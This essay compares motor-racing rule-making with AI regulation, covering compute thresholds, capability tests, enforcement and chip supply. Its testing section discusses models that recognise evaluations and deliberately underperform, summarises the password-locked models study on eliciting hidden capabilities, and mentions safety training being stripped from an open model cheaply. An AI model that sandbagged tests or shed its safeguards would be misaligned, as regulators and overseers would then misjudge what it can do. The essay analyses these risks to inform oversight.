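Capability thresholds avoid the efficiency problem, because a small model that can help make a weapon crosses the same threshold as a large one. But a developer can only test a model that already exists. It can test unfinished versions during training and try to predict the final result from smaller models, but sudden improvements or later fine-tuning may make the prediction wrong. In racing, an official who finds that a car is too fast can slow it by adding weight before the next event. An AI regulator can restrict the next training run, but the existing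 model keeps its abilities, and a thief could copy it.

A developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts on its own computers, but Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that it can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computation. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how the versions that other people make from it will behave.

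### Adjusting compute limits by an index

Lifland and colleagues propose something closer to balance of performance. Their plan would divide a company's compute among customers, safety and research. The government would measure the capabilities of leading models and adjust the required shares accordingly. They suggest using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. They would like the score to include some private tests, which developers could not train their models to pass.

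Estimates from Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, suggest how large such adjustments might have to be. With training compute fixed, they would expect capability to rise by about 0.3 units a year. If AI assistance doubled that to 0.6, a regulator would have to cut training compute by 83% a year to keep the rise at 0.3.

The regulator would not need to predict that algorithms would improve faster, because the index would show it, though it might not do so quickly. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic varied widely depending on how it analysed the data. A regulator could need many months of results to distinguish a real acceleration from noise. Changes to research compute also take time to affect finished models, so the regulator would be reacting to decisions that companies had made months earlier.

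Linking the index to compute would also reverse developers' incentives. Companies now want high scores because these attract customers, and the usual worry is that they tune their models to the tests. If a high score meant less compute for research, they would have a reason to score lower. Even on private tests, they could do this without falsifying anything, for example by giving a model less time to reason or weaker tools.

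Tombazis's argument applies here to products but not to models that a company uses only internally. A company that sells a model has to show customers what the model can do, so it cannot hide those abilities for long. It does not need to show outsiders a model that does the company's own research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let third parties test internal models.

An AI model, unlike a racing car, might deliberately underperform in a test without its developer's knowledge. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This does not mean that they underperform, but it would be hard for a model to underperform only in tests if it could not recognise them.

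Testers can try to uncover hidden abilities by training the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the poor performance themselves. A model that deliberately resisted the extra training might be harder to unlock, and testers may have no good examples of a task that no human can do.

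Lifland and colleagues also suggest a limit on capability that relies little on tests. To slow automated research, they would let a company use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Age is a proxy for capability, but records can establish it, and poor test results would not change it. Companies might still argue about when a model finished training if they kept updating it.

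### Compute as a filter, capability as the decision

If regulators use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, they don't have to test every model thoroughly. But this arrangement can miss a dangerous model that uses too little compute to qualify for testing or performs poorly in the tests.

Toh and Jain would combine the measures differently, by sorting AI systems into three tiers with tighter control of access in each higher tier. A system would go in the highest tier indicated by any one of their criteria, which include its capability, its autonomy and the field in which people will use it. Training compute would set a minimum level of control, while tests for dangerous capabilities would carry the most weight in identifying the most restricted systems. The tests could therefore put a small model in the top tier, but they could not move a very large model below the level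 set by its compute.

Suppose a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models, tests catch 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If a model faces restrictions only when both measures flag it, the rule catches 72% of dangerous models. If either measure is enough, it catches 98%. The 2022 export rule for chips covered only those that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia escaped it by going below just one. In practice the errors may well be related, because a small model that reasons for a long time could stay under the compute threshold and also be good at recognising tests.

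The stricter rule restricts more harmless models, and somebody has to test the small ones. Regulators could limit the testing work by using quick tests for small models and reserving thorough ones for those that do unexpectedly well. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the quick tests, so regulators would also need to run some thorough tests on models chosen at random.

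The EU's rule falls between these designs, because the Commission can exempt a model above the compute threshold or designate one below it. For a model above the threshold, low scores are only evidence for an exemption, and the Commission can ask how hard the developer tried to get high ones. A model below the threshold is exempt by default, so its developer has little reason to find out whether it is dangerous unless the Commission or somebody else tests it.

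## How limits are enforced and renewed, in racing and in AI

Endurance racing organisers can correct their limits before every race. Formula 1 mostly makes a large cut every few years, often after an accident or a jump in speed, and the teams then recover as much of the lost performance as they can before the next cut.

### Lap times after six cuts

Pole times, the fastest laps in qualifying, give a rough measure of how long a cut's effect lasted. The table covers six of the largest cuts, each measured at a circuit whose layout stayed the same over the seasons compared.

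| Cut | Circuit | Season before | First season under the rule | First season faster than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floors, 1983 | Monza | 1:28.473 | 1:29.122 (+0.7%) | 1984 (1:26.584) |
| Lower turbo boost, 1988, then a turbo ban, 1989 | Monza | 1:23.460 | 1:25.974 (+3.0%) | 1990 (1:22.533) |
| 3-litre engines, 1995 | Suzuka | 1:37.209 | 1:38.023 (+0.8%) | 1997 (1:36.071) |
| Grooved tyres and narrower cars, 1998 | Suzuka | 1:36.071 | 1:36.293 (+0.2%) | 2000 (1:35.825) |
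| Less downforce, 2009 | Barcelona | 1:21.813 | 1:20.527 (−1.6%) | 2009 |
| Fuel-flow limit and new engines, 2014 | Suzuka | 1:30.915 | 1:32.506 (+1.7%) | 2016 (1:30.647) |

At these circuits, every cut had worn off by its third season. Flat floors slowed the leaders very little. Formula 1's *1982 Italian Grand Prix* gives Mario Andretti's pole lap as 1 minute 28.473 seconds, only 0.6 seconds faster than the 1983 pole lap, and by 1984 the turbo engines had gained enough power to more than make up for this. The turbo ban did not slow the cars. Ayrton Senna's 1989 pole lap at Monza, without a turbo, was 2.3 seconds faster than his turbocharged lap of the year before.

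How quickly pole times recovered after the 2014 rules depended on the circuit. At Monza, where long straights matter most, they recovered in the second season. At Barcelona, which has more fast corners, the 2016 pole time was still 1.3 seconds slower than in 2013. Pole times there did not recover until 2017, the fourth season, when the rules had changed again. RaceFans' *Lap Time Watch* reported that the wider cars of 2017 met a target of lapping Barcelona at least five seconds faster than in 2015.

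Tyres also complicate the comparison. The 2009 rules reduced downforce but brought back smooth tyres, which grip better than grooved ones, so the faster laps at Barcelona do not show that teams recovered all the lost downforce over one winter. At Suzuka, the pole time fell by 3.3 seconds between 2000 and 2001, after Michelin entered the championship to compete with Bridgestone and the FIA legalised traction control. Together, those two changes affected lap time more than any cut in the table.

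Fuel rules and circuit changes also make lap times harder to compare. In 2008 and 2009, drivers qualified with the fuel they would use to start the race, so a pole time partly reflected a team's strategy. Monza's corners changed in 1995 and 2000, so laps there can't be compared across those years.

Monaco offers a second check on the turbo ban because its layout stayed the same from 1986 to 1996, according to flyinglap's *Monte Carlo*. In 1988, the last turbo season, the pole time there was 1:23.998, according to Formula 1's results. In 1992 Nigel Mansell took pole with 1:19.495, beating the previous year's record by nearly a second, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. In 1993, after the FIA had required narrower tyres, the pole time was about a second slower.

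The cuts look weak individually, but together they worked much better. Max Verstappen's 2025 pole lap at Monza averaged 264.7 kilometres an hour, the fastest in the championship's history, according to Formula 1's *Facts and Stats*. Keke Rosberg's 1985 lap of Silverstone had averaged 259, so the record rose by about 2% in 40 years. Slower corners at many circuits explain part of this, but a series of cuts that each lasted up to three years seems to have kept speeds nearly level.

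Formula 1's 2022 rules were meant to help cars follow each other closely. In *The computing powerhouse that gives F1 faith over its 2026 car plan*, Pat Symonds, then the sport's chief technical officer, conceded that teams had regained downforce faster than expected. But he said the new cars should be compared with what the old ones would have become, because the old cars had been getting worse at following every year. By that standard, a cut can still help after lap times have recovered. Nobody can measure how much, because teams never built the cars that the old rules would have allowed.

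### Studies of rule changes

Economists have mostly studied whether new rules make the racing closer. Mastromarco and Runkel (2009), in *Rule changes and competitive balance in Formula One motor racing*, treat the FIA as a business that earns more when the cars perform well and when the result is uncertain. In their model, a rule change makes performance more expensive for every team, which lowers performance but makes the result more uncertain.

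Suppose two teams compete, and a unit of performance costs 1 for the better team and 2 for the other. In the simplest version of the model, the better team wins two thirds of the points. If a new rule adds 1 to both costs, the better team's share falls to 60% and the teams' combined performance falls by 40%. The FIA makes the change if it earns more from closer racing than it loses from slower cars.

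Mastromarco and Runkel's 2004 working paper tests the model on the seasons from 1950 to 2003. The FIA changed more rules after one-sided seasons. A 10% increase in safety rules went with a 2.8% smaller spread in the teams' points, and a 10% increase in other rules went with a 5.6% smaller spread. The direction of the effect is plausible, but an unusually one-sided season would probably be followed by a closer one even under the same rules, so the estimates may overstate the effect of rule changes. Counting rules also gives a new cockpit dimension the same weight as a new engine.

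Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, measured how much the order of the cars changed between the start and finish of 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024, and estimated from the data when the trend shifted. Their main test found three shifts, in 1965, 1981 and 1992. The first matches the move to 3-litre engines, and the second came as the governing body restricted ground effect and the teams signed a new commercial agreement. They found no comparable rule change around 1992 and attribute that shift to fewer breakdowns. The number of shifts varied from one to four, depending on the minimum time the test required between them.

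Most of the major rule changes visibly affected this measure, especially in their first year, though recent ones had less effect. The stronger first-year effect fits the idea that a limit works best before engineers have adapted to it.

*Driving performance via exploration in changing environments* (Marino, Aversa and colleagues, 2015) suggests why. The researchers scored 30 years of rule changes from 0 to 3 in each of six areas of the car, then scored each team's optional innovations in the same way. Some innovation improved a team's results, but too much harmed them. The best innovation score was about 2.1 when rule changes were small and about 1.1 when they were large.

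Marino and colleagues explain this by the need for a racing car's parts to suit each other. A big rule change disturbs all of them at once, and a team that also adds new technology has even more to fit together. In 2009, Ferrari, McLaren, BMW and Renault raced with a new system that stored energy from braking and returned 80 horsepower for 6.6 seconds a lap. The system was heavy and upset the balance of the cars. Brawn and Red Bull did not use it and won 14 of the 17 races between them.

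Marino and colleagues class Brawn's double diffuser as low innovation because diffusers were familiar, but it was the most disputed design of the year. Their measure also compares teams with the season's winner, so it cannot show how fast the whole field recovered. Their results still suggest that a large, infrequent change disrupts teams more than a series of small ones. But a large change also requires a lot of new wording, which teams can exploit, as they did in 2009.

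### How the FIA drafts and corrects rules

Symonds had worked on the research behind the 2009 rules and later called it "laughable". He said the engineers who wrote the rules knew what they intended and did not read the text as a rival would. For 2022, a group of five or six people designed a car to test the draft rules, then tried to get around them as a team would. They found a few sensitive areas and revised the wording.

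To match teams that employ hundreds of people, the drafters needed a lot of computing. They rented it from Amazon, which cut the time for a simulation from 60 hours to ten. Amazon is also a sponsor and benefits from publicizing that comparison, but the approach is sound because the testing restrictions limit the teams' computing but not the rule-maker's. An AI regulator could copy the exercise by paying engineers to build the most capable model they can below a proposed threshold.

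Technical directives are the fastest tool once a season has started. At the German Grand Prix in July 2012, an FIA inspector reported that Red Bull's engine settings reduced torque in a way that might help the car's grip and aerodynamics. The stewards did not accept all of the team's arguments but found no breach of the rules as written. Before the next race, a week later, the FIA issued a directive restricting such settings.

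A directive works less well if teams can claim an exception. In 2011, teams used exhaust gas to increase downforce even when the driver was off the throttle. The FIA restricted this for the British Grand Prix, but engine makers said they needed some of the flow for reliability, and each objected to the others' concessions. The FIA dropped the restriction after one race and wrote a firmer rule for 2012. In the 2026 compression-ratio dispute, it negotiated a new test with the manufacturers, which took months but avoided a similar fight.

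The FIA can act without the teams' agreement on safety grounds. Roland Ratzenberger and Ayrton Senna died at Imola on the last weekend of April 1994. Four weeks later, at the Spanish Grand Prix, the FIA required smaller diffusers and modified front wings, and it made further changes in June and July. Some teams sat out the first practice session in Spain because they thought the rushed modifications were dangerous. NASCAR has acted even faster, reducing the size of the holes in its restrictor plates within days.

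Freezing a design stops engineers from recovering performance through the frozen part. Formula 1 froze its 2.4-litre engines from 2007 to 2013, apart from changes for reliability, cost or fairness, and capped their speed at 19,000 revolutions a minute and later 18,000. This held engine power fairly steady. But teams could still use the exhaust from a frozen engine to gain performance, and the 2011 dispute was about engines working partly as air pumps for the diffuser.

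### Control of the hardware

Traction control reduces engine power when the driven wheels start to spin. The FIA banned it for 1994 along with other electronic aids, then had to look for it in software that each team had written itself. That summer, analysts working for the FIA found a hidden menu option for automatic starts in Benetton's code. Benetton said it had not used the system in races, and the FIA could not prove otherwise. By 2001 the FIA had given up policing the ban and made traction control legal.

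The FIA banned traction control again in 2008, but this time it required every car to use the same electronic control unit, built by a sister company of the McLaren team. Teams could adjust the settings but could no longer run their own secret programs. Inspectors could also compare cars directly, which helped them notice Red Bull's settings in 2012. Suspicions about traction control persisted because a team can still shape how an engine delivers its power, but the FIA has been able to keep the ban ever since.

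According to Milan's *Innovation in Racing* (2025), standard parts that nobody may alter end development altogether, while parts that a team develops with a supplier spread new ideas. The standard control unit was meant to end development. Doing the same with AI chips would cause more problems, because the same chip can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or simulate the weather.

Since July 1994, every Formula 1 car has carried a plank under its floor, a simple device that solved the ride-height problem the governing body could not solve in 1981. The plank starts 10 millimetres thick and wears down if the car runs too low. Inspectors measure it after the race, and the car is illegal if the plank is thinner than 9 millimetres. Because the wear happens on the track, a suspension that raises the car before inspection cannot hide it. Michael Schumacher lost a win because of plank wear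 within weeks of the rule's introduction, and both McLarens lost their results in Las Vegas for the same reason in November 2025.

AI has nothing equivalent yet. Barnett recommends building chips that run only after their location is verified, and developing ways for a monitor to tell training from other work. These exist mainly as prototypes. They would have to withstand a government that wanted to defeat them, which is a much harder requirement than the control unit had to meet.

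### Toyota's restrictor

Unlike the teams in most of the racing cases so far, Toyota's rally team in 1995 could not argue that it had complied. The rules required all the air for the car's turbocharged engine to pass through a 34-millimetre restrictor fixed close to the turbocharger. Inspectors at the Rally of Catalonia that October found that the restrictor on the team's cars could move.

When mechanics tightened the hose clamp with a special tool, springs held the restrictor about 5 millimetres further from the turbocharger than the rules allowed, and air flowed in around it. When an inspector took the hose off, the springs moved the restrictor back to its legal position. The FIA's president, Max Mosley, admired the workmanship but had no doubt that the cheating was deliberate. The device gave the engine an estimated quarter more air and perhaps 50 more horsepower.

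The FIA stripped Toyota and its drivers of all their 1995 points and banned the team from the championship for 12 months. The team came back in August 1997 with a new car.

Toyota's penalty was far heavier than anything that followed the Ferrari fuel-flow affair because inspectors had the device itself as evidence. A hidden AI training run leaves less evidence of that kind, apart from the chips and their records. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is also mild compared with the loss of two seasons, although the Commission can keep a model off the market, which is closer to a ban.

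### How often the AI rules change

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. By July 2026 the Commission had not used this power.

Amending the rule would be slow even if the Commission wanted to, because the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by three more. If training efficiency triples each year, an operation becomes 1.7 times as useful over those six months. The Commission can reinterpret the rule faster through guidelines, as it did in 2025 for counting compute. Guidelines work rather like racing's technical directives, but they cannot change the threshold.

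American export rules have changed much more often. The main changes since October 2022 came after gaps of 12, 15, 3, 3, 6 and 10 months, and two of them loosened the rules or reversed an earlier decision. Formula 1 has moved at about the same pace, with the double diffuser lasting two seasons.

But the delay matters more with chips, because an export authority can only block further sales. When the FIA bans a part, teams have to take it off their cars by the next race, so they lose any advantage the FIA had allowed by mistake. The H800s that Chinese companies bought before the 2023 rule kept working, so DeepSeek could train V3 on them.

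### Where racing is a poor guide

Teams choose to enter Formula 1, and in doing so accept the FIA's rules, inspections and penalties. They can leave if they dislike the terms and can be expelled for cheating. Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) credits much of the sport's success to this arrangement. The FIA governs the cars, the tracks, spending and the drivers' media duties. It investigates quickly, and teams readily report each other.

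Chatham House thinks bank regulators could learn from this more directive style, but acknowledges that they might cite foreign competition, lobbying and a shortage of staff as obstacles. AI regulators face all three. No authority can stop China or the United States from developing AI, and a country that stays outside an agreement keeps developing it.

Inspection is easier in racing too. Every car runs in public, is timed, and goes to the inspectors afterwards. An AI company can train a model and use it for months without outsiders seeing it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* counters that governments could put inspectors in laboratories and data centres, as they do with nuclear plants and banks, and that hiding a training run from them would be extremely hard. That seems right for large sites that inspectors know about, but it does not cover sites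 they don't know about or a government that refuses to let them in.

Barnett points to the arms treaties that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those treaties covered missiles, which are large and hard to copy. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, and no known method lets one country prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

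A rule that regularly fails for a season and then gets fixed is tolerable in sport, but might not be for a catastrophically dangerous AI model. If the FIA takes a year to close a gap, the wrong team may win a championship. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of such a model. Training the model might take 10,000 chips or more, but running it might take only a few. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett works for an institute that favours strict limits, but the point about copying is hard to dispute.

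An AI regulator has one advantage over the FIA, which wants fast cars. The FIA deliberately raised speeds in 2017, and in Mastromarco and Runkel's model it loses money whenever the cars get slower. Formula 1's lap times therefore show what happens when a rule-maker wants to limit speed but also wants the cars to look impressively fast. NASCAR, by contrast, wanted lower speeds at its two fastest tracks, kept tightening its limits, and held speeds down for decades.

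Racing's safety record is also encouraging, but limiting inputs had little to do with it. Chatham House counts 12 drivers killed in Formula 1 races from 1970 to 1999 and one since 2000, although the cars are no slower. It credits detailed safety rules and inventions such as the halo, a titanium frame that protects the driver's head. The closest equivalent in AI would be safeguards that work on very capable models.

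### The concentrated supply of chips

Barnett thinks limits on AI could still work, mainly because a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. A government that monitors the factories can count new chips as they leave. Most existing computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

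Racing has used the same sort of control. While Bridgestone and Michelin competed, both had to keep making faster tyres. Since 2007 Formula 1 has had a single tyre supplier, which can slow every car by supplying harder tyres, and teams can't buy from anyone else. At Monza, the pole time was half a second slower in 2007 than in 2006, though a new limit on engine speed was partly responsible.

The comparison also shows the weakness of relying on supply. Racing tyres wear out in a few dozen laps and go back to the supplier, so a change to the tyres takes effect at once. AI chips work for years, and their owners keep them. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding those already sold, and the number outside the main countries is growing quickly. A limit on supply would therefore take effect slowly and last only until other countries could build competitive factories of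 their own. For that reason, Barnett would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Barnett would also steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips.

### The American refusal of September 2026

All of these tools depend on governments being willing to use them. Before a meeting between the American and Chinese governments planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, argued that AI control needed more time and that the two countries could start to create it at the meeting.

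On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown and said America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Xi was meanwhile promoting a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that the two countries might be unable to agree on a limit that each could verify.

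This is good evidence that political support was missing in September, but it provides little evidence about whether a limit would work. "Collapsed" is too strong, since researchers and at least one company were still proposing detailed plans in November. Trump gave the familiar reason that nobody wants to slow down alone.

Political support for limits can also appear suddenly after an accident. NASCAR introduced restrictor plates after a car nearly went into the crowd at Talladega, and Formula 1 cut downforce within a month of the deaths at Imola. Teams that had resisted slower cars for years accepted them, with some complaint, because they had seen the danger. A serious AI accident might persuade governments in the same way, but waiting for one is dangerous because somebody might already have copied the model that causes it.
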